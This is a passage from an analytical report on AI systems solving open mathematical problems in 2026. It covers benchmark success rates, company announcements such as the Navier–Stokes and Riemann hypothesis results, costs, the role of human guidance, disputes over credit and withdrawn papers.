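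Even $44,000 may be cheap for settling a famous conjecture. At an illustrative $100 an hour, it would pay a mathematician for 440 hours, or 11 working weeks, and experts had failed to solve several of these problems for more than 60 years. But the buyer cannot choose which problem gets solved. Someone who wanted the answer to one particular conjecture on Bloom's list would probably have spent the money and received nothing.

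### Easier conjectures and earlier sweeps

AI does far better on open problems that few people have tried. OEIS Open takes its 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database that anyone can contribute to with an editor's approval. George Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with 2,649 conjectures and had Gemini choose 500 that seemed interesting but were not famous.

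One example, from 2025, concerns the remainders when 1², 2², …, *n*² are each divided by *n*. The conjecture is that their sum never exceeds (*n*² − 1)/2. For *n* = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the bound is 12. Claude Fable 5 proved the conjecture for $86 using fairly advanced number theory. Other solutions relied heavily on computation. For example, Fable 5 disproved a 2013 conjecture of Zhi-Wei Sun by showing that it fails for *n* = 550,172.

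With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%, GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system had solved 9% at a similar cost, using a much more elaborate search but a slightly older model. Fable 5 solved 44% of a random sample of 100 of the conjectures with a limit of $200, but none of Bloom's 68 with a limit of $300.

Most of that difference probably comes from how much attention the conjectures had received. Sun alone proposed 37% of those in OEIS Open, and 47% concern sequences whose database entries list no references or links. Many may have been open only because no expert had spent a week on them.

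Larger budgets helped, but with steeply diminishing returns. Raising the limit tenfold added about ten percentage points to the share of conjectures solved. For example, if raising the limit from $20 to $200 per conjecture increased the number solved out of 100 from 34 to 44, the 56 still unsolved would cost another $180 each. The ten extra solutions would therefore cost more than $10,000 in total, or over $1,000 each.

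Earlier sweeps of Erdős problems used whatever problems were in the database. Aletheia attempted 700 in December 2025 and answered 13 correctly (1.9%). Four of those answers were new (0.6% of the 700). A database of AI attempts compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven showed success rates of 1% to 2% in January 2026, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

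Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements from Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain, some of the statements were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled.

The problems became much harder over the nine months, so the rates of 1.9%, 2.5% and 3% may understate progress. Aletheia's four new answers were minor, whereas Bloom chose his conjectures for their importance. The first two sweeps also took place when more of the easy problems were left.

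Some of those easy problems were not open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the example of Erdős problem 397, which AI solved in January 2026 and which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. *From Solvers to Research* points out that a sweep that relies on the database's labels does not independently establish how many of its problems are open.

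Aletheia also had an easier task because it could write its proofs in ordinary language. The system in *LeanMarathon* later formalized the paper on problem 1051, which includes Aletheia's proof, using 111 lemmas and theorems. In FrontierMath Erdős, a single model had to both find and formalize the proof within one budget.

### AI models as judges

A third way to grade solutions is to have AI models read them, which allows proofs in ordinary language without the need for expert referees. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 unsolved problems in mathematics and 36 in physics. Seven AI systems had up to 12 hours for each problem, with no internet access. Four AI models, some of which were also among the seven tested, then judged every solution.

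GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 14.0%. The four judges credited it with solving 15, 13, 9 and 9 of the 82 problems, so its score ranged from 11% to 18% depending on the judge. All four accepted its answer to a question about Linus Pauling's method for estimating the disorder in ice.

The judge from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave higher scores to both OpenAI systems than any other judge did, and lower scores to the five other systems. It may have been better at spotting errors or may have favoured arguments written in a familiar style. Telling which would require expert grading of the same solutions.

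The judges also gave credit for partial progress, and in 84% of the reviews they decided that Astra had either solved the problem or made a substantial advance. If that is even roughly right, all-or-nothing tests leave out a lot of useful work. However, the judges disagreed about partial progress too, and a substantial advance is harder to define than a complete proof.

In a separate trial, the model Qwen3.8-Max solved five problems without internet access and five with it, according to the same judge, but only two problems were in both groups. A system can therefore get the same score twice while solving mostly different problems.

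### Why 98% on one test and 3% on another

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. These scores and the ones in this table are all success rates, but on very different groups of problems.

| Test | Problems | Grading | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 103 unsolved problems with checkable answers | Checking programs and an AI filter | 6% |
| OEIS Open | 492 little-studied conjectures | Lean | 30% |
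| OEIS Open, random sample | 100 of the same conjectures, with a larger budget | Lean | 44% |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 problems from mathematics and physics papers | Four AI judges | 14% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 important and difficult conjectures | Lean | 3% |

The way the problems were selected probably explains most of the gap, since people had already solved every problem in Tier 4 and none of Bloom's. A model that could solve any problem a good specialist could solve might score close to 100% on Tier 4 and zero on Bloom's problems.

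A lack of money is unlikely to be the main cause. In the October round of First Proof, Astra solved 70% of the problems at an average cost of $3.60 each. Its budget per problem in FrontierMath Erdős was 83 times that average.

Working on an Erdős conjecture also requires deciding whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Two of Astra's five solutions were disproofs. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that the conjecture in problem 74 was true, but Astra proved it false.

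Formalization accounts for an unknown part of the gap. Tier 4 requires only an answer, while FrontierMath Erdős requires every step of a proof in Lean. The results on OEIS Open show that models can write such proofs when a conjecture involves only whole numbers and simple operations. Astra's solutions to problems 74 and 126 used elementary methods, and its proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture was short. A strict budget favours proofs like these. A solution as long as the one to the unit distance problem, which took 1.2 million lines of Lean, would have had little chance.

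Researchers could measure this effect by giving Astra the same 68 conjectures and asking for proofs in ordinary language. Experts would then have to read the proofs, and at Aletheia's rate of 16 checks per correct answer, their work could cost more than the computing. It would be cheaper to search the records of the 66 failed attempts for correct arguments that Astra never managed to formalize.

None of these percentages estimates *p* for the questions mathematicians work on day to day. Those questions are usually less famous than Bloom's conjectures but have had more expert attention than many in OEIS Open. First Proof comes closer, but it includes only questions that someone has answered. A better sample would consist of questions that mathematicians register when they begin work on them, including those they later abandon.

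## Open problems that AI companies solved in 2026, read as evidence

The best-known results of 2026 came from AI companies, which chose the problems themselves and often used models that nobody else could try. Between May and December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced solutions to famous problems in geometry, algebra, number theory, fluid dynamics and computer science. These results are far more impressive than anything from the controlled tests, but the companies published much less about how they got them.

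### The record from May to December

The first was the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May. In a large square grid with points one unit apart, each point has four neighbours, so *n* points give about 2*n* pairs at distance one. Erdős found a way to get slightly more from a grid and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which the number of pairs at distance one grows like *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model built a grid in a higher dimension, where special symmetries put more pairs at the same distance, and then flattened it onto the plane. The combinatorialist Noga Alon called the solution "an outstanding achievement" in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

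In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that move points using polynomial formulas, such as the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Another polynomial map, from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*), reverses that one. The conjecture was that a polynomial map always has a polynomial reverse if it scales area or volume by the same nonzero factor at every point. Claude's counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions, so mathematicians could check it with algebra. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had verified it by the next morning.

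OpenAI published ten results on 1 August, all from an internal version of Astra. They include the existence of non-sofic groups and tighter limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. Another result concerns networks in which a coloured line joins every pair of points. With two colours, any network of six points contains a triangle of a single colour. Astra proved that the number of points needed to force such a triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.

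In September, OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000 with a prize of $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, or "blow up". It can if a smooth outside force is allowed to act on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inward and speeds up as it shrinks and stretches into a thin strand. Several terms in the equations become enormous and have to cancel almost exactly. The remainder is the outside force, which must stay smooth.

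On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers, grouped into 372 families of related results. One paper gives a new method for multiplying large square tables of numbers, a basic operation in computing. With the school method, doubling the width of the tables takes eight times as much work. The best previous method reduced that factor to about 5.2 for extremely large tables, and the new one reduces it to about 4.8. Another paper shows that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how the primes are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis implies a limit of 1/2.

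Twelve days later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the Lean version to a day after the proof.

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. In a letter that thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces in part, he explains that the proof derives from Stepanov's proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on functions with repeated zeros, which have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Claude's key suggestion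 was to imitate these zeros with a very long chain of theta lifts, a construction from number theory. The chain has √*X* links for a sum over *X* numbers.

Four days later, OpenAI solved what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. One result is a strongly polynomial method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under simple limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. "Strongly polynomial" means that the method is efficient and that its number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the data have. The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

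On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. A square matrix of complex numbers always maps some direction to itself. The problem is whether something similar holds for every bounded operator, the equivalent of a matrix, on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, the paper constructs an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero subspace and the whole space.

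### What the companies disclosed

The table lists what is known about how each result was obtained. A dash means only that the table gives no figure; the company may have published one.

| Result | Problems tried | Agents and cost | Human guidance | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | "A collection of Erdős problems" | — | Mathematicians checked and simplified the proof | Yes, later |
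| Jacobian (July) | — | — | Akhil Mathew prompted the question | Lean and Isabelle, within about a day |
| Ten results (August) | Ten, plus an unstated number of failures | About $2,000 of tokens for the ten solutions | People helped prepare the papers | Lean, all ten |
| Forced Navier–Stokes (September) | All six open Millennium problems and some others | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, "millions of dollars" | Staff redirected agents and passed ideas between groups | Lean, in 17 more hours |
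| 372 results (October) | About 4,000 | Mostly one agent, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Mostly a single prompt | 127 at release, about 42% by late November |
| Local smoothing (October) | — | — | — | Lean |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes (November) | — | — | Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with AI | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | — | Internal Claude model, about six weeks | Alpöge chose the approach | Lean, certified the next day |
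| Linear programming and Hirsch (November) | — | — | — | Lean for Hirsch |
| Invariant subspace (December) | — | Internal Claude model | Anthropic researchers confirmed the argument | Yes |

In September, OpenAI helped set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise AI companies. The group urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used for each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In October, OpenAI followed some of this advice, giving the number of problems attempted and the average computing per result, but not the prompts or computing for individual problems, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported.

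Tao's complaints about unreported failures, costs, human help and earlier work apply more to some of these announcements than to others. How much each omission matters depends on which threshold the result is supposed to show that AI has crossed.

### The missing failures

According to thezvi, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in August that the company had also tried "other major problems without success", though it hadn't spent much on each. OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out at the time in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

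Readers cannot calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the system attempted. The same announcement could come from a system that solves 3% of problems or one that solves 30%, because the first has a 95% chance of solving at least one problem in 100 attempts and the second has about the same chance in eight.

But one success on a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes is informative however many failures came before it, because a system that cannot do advanced mathematics will not by chance produce a long proof that Lean accepts. The proof shows that the system can solve at least one problem that had defeated experts for decades, but not whether it could solve one such problem in five or one in 5,000.

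A company could still get lucky in its choice of problem, since some famous problems may happen to suit AI. In the post on the Riemann hypothesis, thezvi thinks it reasonable to suspect this of earlier results but not of this one, because people had so often named the hypothesis in advance as a test. They therefore did not choose the test to fit the result. Few expected AI to pass it so soon. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. How many other problems Alpöge and Anthropic gave Claude is a separate question.

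Lists of famous problems can partly make up for failures that companies don't report, because anyone can see which problems are still open. Six Millennium problems were open at the start of 2026. OpenAI tried all six in September and solved one. By early December, two of the six had been solved and four were still open.

In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. There were about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none solved with AI. The page listed ten for 2026, all solved with AI, and Pagel found three more claimed solutions that were not yet on it. If solutions arrived at random at a rate of three a year, a year with ten or more would occur about once in 900 years. Hiding failures cannot explain this jump, but a large increase in spending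 could explain part of it.

### What 372 out of 4,000 means

In October, OpenAI said that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems in total. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this isn't a success rate in the usual sense.

The 9.3% is hard to interpret because the 372 are families of results. One family can contain several papers on related questions, and some families make substantial progress on a problem without solving it. The percentage could also be too low, because the model may have solved other problems. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

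The larger difficulty is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the 4,000 problems were. The 9.3% result would be astonishing if most were famous, but if most were obscure, it would be less impressive than the 30% that Claude Opus 4.8 scored on the little-studied conjectures in OEIS Open. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model wrote some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of the 4,000 were not problems that any mathematician had posed.

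Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. That list would be at least as useful as the papers. Researchers could sort the failures by field, compare them with the successes and see which ones the next model can solve. They could also check how many had already been solved.

*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a count by Proof of Atlas in which the release includes 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, or 18%. If the ranking was made without knowledge of the results, 18% is a better measure than 9.3%, because outsiders chose the problems. It is also in the same range as the 25% of Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures that people and AI systems had solved by the end of October.

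### What the results cost

The Navier–Stokes result cost far more than the August results. OpenAI executives put the figure in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI published the number of tokens its agents wrote, which allows a more precise estimate of the cost. They wrote about 300 billion across all the problems in the September effort, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. These figures are only a guide, because OpenAI used a more capable model that has no public price.

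At an illustrative $100 an hour, $15 million would pay for 150,000 hours of a mathematician's time, or about 75 working years. Mathematicians have almost certainly spent more time than that on Navier–Stokes alone since Jean Leray's work on it in 1934. But spending $15 million doesn't guarantee a solution to a Millennium problem, since the same effort failed on the other five.

The number of agents alone also doesn't show how much the effort varied. Before the Navier–Stokes work, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours each, or about 5,000 agent-hours in total, on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They proved that solutions to these equations can blow up with no outside force. If 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours. The true figure is lower because OpenAI moved many of them over from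 other problems partway through.

In October, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 4,000 attempts took that much, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each of the 372 families. The true figure is probably higher, because failed attempts used more computing than successful ones in the tests that recorded both.

None of these figures includes the cost of training the models or the salaries of the staff who ran them. A company that already has the model can ignore the training cost when deciding whether to try another problem, but anyone comparing AI with human mathematicians over several years has to count it, even though the same training also supports everything else the model does.

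### How much people helped

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gets the middle grade for autonomy, C, on Feng and colleagues' proposed scale, because Alpöge and Claude both made essential contributions. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so he could hardly have completed the proof alone. It is unknown whether Claude could have done so without his direction.

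Navier–Stokes is harder to grade. OpenAI's staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the question, asking some to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. When the agents unexpectedly solved the Euler problem, staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents onto it and showed them the Euler solution. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. They also switched to a newer model version during the work.

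OpenAI says the agents produced the mathematical content of those later prompts, which would justify grade A, the highest for autonomy. But people made several of the decisions about which line of work to pursue. Those decisions are part of research, so the people who made them deserve some of the credit, just as a research director would for moving thousands of staff onto the right problem without writing an equation.

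The October results would be the strongest evidence of autonomy if OpenAI's description is accurate. The company says a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. According to thezvi, the prompt stated that, even for an open problem, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the exceptions included the work on the zeta function, and that people edited that paper to make it easier to read.

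Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but the proof contains no record of who suggested the idea. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

The simplest way for a person to help an AI is to ask it a good question. Claude produced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). The problem was already famous, so choosing it took little insight. Deciding to look for a counterexample may have mattered more, because most mathematicians believed the conjecture.

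### Earlier work and the Navier–Stokes dispute

Companies have overstated the novelty of AI results before. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom did not know about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported.

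The August results were new, but two of the most exciting relied on recent work that OpenAI had not properly credited. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The proof that non-sofic groups exist combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI first said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and later changed the wording.

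Miller considers this plagiarism. The result's value as evidence of ability depends on how much of the argument the model had to find. Neither paper contained the solution, and the specialists who knew both had not combined them. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". The result is good evidence that Astra can connect existing ideas in ways experts have missed, and weaker evidence that it can invent a new method for a problem on which everyone is stuck.

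The dispute over Navier–Stokes raises a similar question about unpublished work. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who by then had shown that the Euler equations can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method, which the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denies. Scientific American reported that OpenAI solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but that its solution to Navier–Stokes used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

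OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work. It considers anonymised data from the pair's use of its products unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. The agents also had access to a stored copy of the internet.

If Buckmaster is right that the method reached the model, the agents started with an approach that worked for a fluid without viscosity and extended it to the harder problem with viscosity, which was still a major achievement. If OpenAI is right, the agents also found the approach themselves. The two accounts differ on originality and credit, but in both the agents completed a proof that nobody had published.

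The rumour may also have helped, because it led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on problems that it might otherwise have left for later. But the rumour was wrong, as the pair had not yet solved any Millennium problem.

Training data is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, but it is unfinished and takes a different approach. Alpöge had help from another AI company's model. The timeline in his letter begins with a result that OpenAI published in October.

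### Unchecked and withdrawn papers

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked more thoroughly than any other result on the list. The Lean community ran several proof checkers and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the same statement as in Mathlib, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks independently and found no errors.

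A formal check can also assume earlier results. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance disproof that has only 14,831 lines because it accepts two published theorems without proving them. The full version has 1.2 million lines, about 80 times as many. The developers of the shorter version compared its statements of the two theorems with the original papers by hand.

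Most of the October results had no formal check when OpenAI released them. Only 127 of the 372 (34%) came with a Lean proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, the share of main results with a Lean proof had risen to about 42%.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers on 7 October, the day after releasing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify what they assumed, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported.

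Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, but the error rate is unknown because nobody could have checked the rest in a day. Errors spread when papers build on each other, so they are likely to come in groups. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Errors would have to be very common to change the overall picture. By late November, about 216 of the 372 main results still had no Lean proof. If a fifth of those were wrong, about 329 results would remain, and the share of the 4,000 problems would fall from 9.3% to 8.2%. Even if one counts only the 127 results that had a Lean proof at release, the share is 3.2%. The lack of information about the 4,000 problems creates much more uncertainty.

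A correct result may still be of little use to mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the papers in or near his field and found only seven relevant. Just one had been formally verified. This is one expert's impression of a small sample, but it suggests that OpenAI counts more results as significant than Buzzard does.

Many of the papers are also hard to read. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, wrote in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) that a human mathematician cannot understand most of the 722 papers. If so, people will be able to use the theorems well before they understand the ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere.

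### Which thresholds the record settles

AI can clearly help an expert do more than the expert could do alone. Showing this would normally require a comparison with similar mathematicians working without AI, but for the Riemann hypothesis, more than 160 years of failed attempts are a reasonable substitute. However, Alpöge is an expert who works at Anthropic and had access to an internal model, so his success is weak evidence of how much a typical mathematician gains from a public one.

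The record also shows that AI can solve a publishable open problem without mathematical help. Each of the ten August results has a Lean proof, and OpenAI says that its system generated all the mathematical arguments. Nobody outside the company can confirm what happened during those runs, but there is other evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom saw GPT-6 Astra prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture under fixed rules, and other models have since repeated some of the companies' results. For example, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the central idea of the unit distance disproof without internet access.

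Several of the results are well above the standard for publication. The Navier–Stokes result is at Level 4, the highest on Feng and colleagues' scale of significance. An autonomous system can probably reach that level, depending on how one counts the help that OpenAI's staff gave.

The companies' figures cannot show whether AI solves open problems more cheaply or reliably than experts. AI was certainly cheaper on the problems it solved, but nobody could have known beforehand which those would be. A fair comparison would need the list of 4,000 problems and the computing used on each, both of which OpenAI has, as well as some record of how much time people had spent on similar problems.

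The record contains almost no evidence about self-sustaining delegation, because an announcement of finished proofs doesn't show what the proofs led to. In the October release, 4,000 questions produced 372 families of results, which could happen even with *R* close to zero. If the model wrote some of the questions, OpenAI may already have relevant data. It would need to report which questions the model wrote, what earlier results they came from and how many of the model's other questions were not worth asking.

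## Dating the change: older models, larger budgets and reliability per step

Observers disagree about when AI's progress in mathematics changed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) likened AI's Olympiad results to entering an ambitious college programme, and the First Proof results of February 2026 to finishing graduate school. Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter, saw the first signs of something big in May. Hindustan Times suggested that the historic day might be 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 papers.

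Each of these dates marks a new result, but a model may have been able to prove a theorem for months before anyone asked it to. In January 2026, according to Alberto, Daniel Litt put AI at about the level of a contest problem, but added that people could probably get more out of the existing models "with some work". By May that estimate was out of date, either because the models had improved or because people had learned to get more out of them. Testing older models on the same problems is one way to find out which.

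### Repeats with older models

The best-documented repeat concerns the unit distance conjecture. After OpenAI announced in May that an internal model had disproved it, the mathematician Xiao Ma got the same result from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes the transcript. Ma told the model that a disproof existed, asked it for a few profound ideas and then asked it to develop one of them.

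The essay objects that OpenAI's announcement had no control. To show that its internal model was a step forward, the company also had to show that earlier models couldn't solve the same problem. Otherwise the success might have come from searching through many Erdős problems, from better prompting or from something that made this problem unusually easy. The title refers to the cartoon elephant who thinks he needs a magic feather to fly. On the most sceptical reading, the new model's only advance was that it didn't need to be told a solution existed.

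The Intrinsic Perspective asked why many more problems weren't being solved if public models were that close. Within two months, they were. According to Alberto, the public model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, then about 50 years old, on 10 July. The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected when any single line is removed, one can choose loops that together run along every line exactly twice. The model had instructions to spend at least eight hours before giving up, and it returned a proof after one. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed on 20 July. By the end of the month, people had announced disproofs of two more conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153.

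Non-sofic groups are a similar case, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved that they exist soon after Astra did. thezvi concludes that there was an "overhang" of proofs that existing models could find once someone asked the right question. However, the report of these later proofs is second-hand and omits the prompts and the number of attempts.

A new result is better evidence for the overhang than a repeat of an earlier one. After OpenAI's August release, the group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio named two more problems in an interview as targets for AI. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that a few days later, a doctoral student in computational biology sent him a solution to one of them, found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The student had no earlier solution to mention to the model, although an expert had already identified the problem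 as promising.

The ability was not limited to one company either. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that by late March researchers had obtained solutions to the same open problem on hypergraphs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI had published the problem only in February.

Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, responded to criticism of the unit distance result by saying that the new model makes such discoveries easier. If that is right, an older model can succeed too, but less often or with a larger budget. Ma's one success is not enough to test this, because it gives no success rate for either model.

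### Why a repeat is easier than a discovery

Knowing that a problem is solvable saves a lot of searching. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of five problems on a list of 1,000, and no chance with the other 995. Someone who doesn't know which five gets one solution per 1,000 attempts on average. Someone who has read an announcement that one of the five was solved needs only five attempts on average, so the same model takes 200 times as many attempts to make the discovery as to repeat it.

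Knowing whether a conjecture is true or false also helps. Schneier on Security sorts most of the AI results up to August into two groups: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. If a model followed expert opinion and made nine attempts at a proof for every attempt at a counterexample, learning that the conjecture was false would let it make ten times as many useful attempts.

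An announcement can also reveal the method. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* attributes the ideas behind the argument, "at least in retrospect", to earlier mathematicians, including Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Older models' training data probably included most of those ideas, so a small hint about which to combine could help them a great deal. A model with web access might find the published proof. The system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro had no internet access when it reached the central idea, but people had still chosen a question they knew had been solved.

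In a fair repeat, testers would withhold all of these hints. They would choose models whose training data end before the first solution appeared, turn off internet access, and mix solved problems with similar open ones. They would accept either a proof or a disproof, run every model several times at several budgets, and publish the failures. If the original success came from a search through hundreds of problems, they would also have to count the resources used in that search.

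The FrontierMath Erdős test in September came close to this, because all five models attempted the same open conjectures under the same limits. GPT-6 Astra solved two every time it tried, while the other four models, including Sol, never did. Within those limits, Astra could do something that Sol could not do reliably, though Sol might have managed it with hints or more money.

GPT-5.2's score on Riemann-bench rose sharply once Surge AI changed its testing conditions, which is equally clear evidence that testers had missed some of the model's ability.

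### When the model and the budget both change

Results on famous problems rarely show whether a better model or a larger budget made the difference. In August, after OpenAI had failed to solve any Millennium problem, Brown said it was possible to push computing "much further", thezvi reports. A month later the company solved Navier–Stokes, using tokens that at public prices would have cost more than 30,000 times as much as those for each August solution. OpenAI had also switched to a more capable model, so the result doesn't show whether August's model would have succeeded with September's budget.

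The Riemann hypothesis offers another before-and-after comparison. In August, Anthropic published an attempt on it by Claude, prompted by Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician. According to METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, Sumner asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model (*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). The successful attempt in November used a different model, but an expert, Levent Alpöge, also chose the approach, and OpenAI had published a related result in between. Running Sumner's prompt on the November model would show how much of the difference came from the model.

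### How steady progress can look sudden

Even if researchers had tested every model fairly, a steady improvement could have looked like a jump. Suppose a proof has a fixed number of steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the proof. The chance of a complete proof is then the reliability per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | 10-step proof | 100-step proof | 500-step proof |
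|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | 0.00002% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

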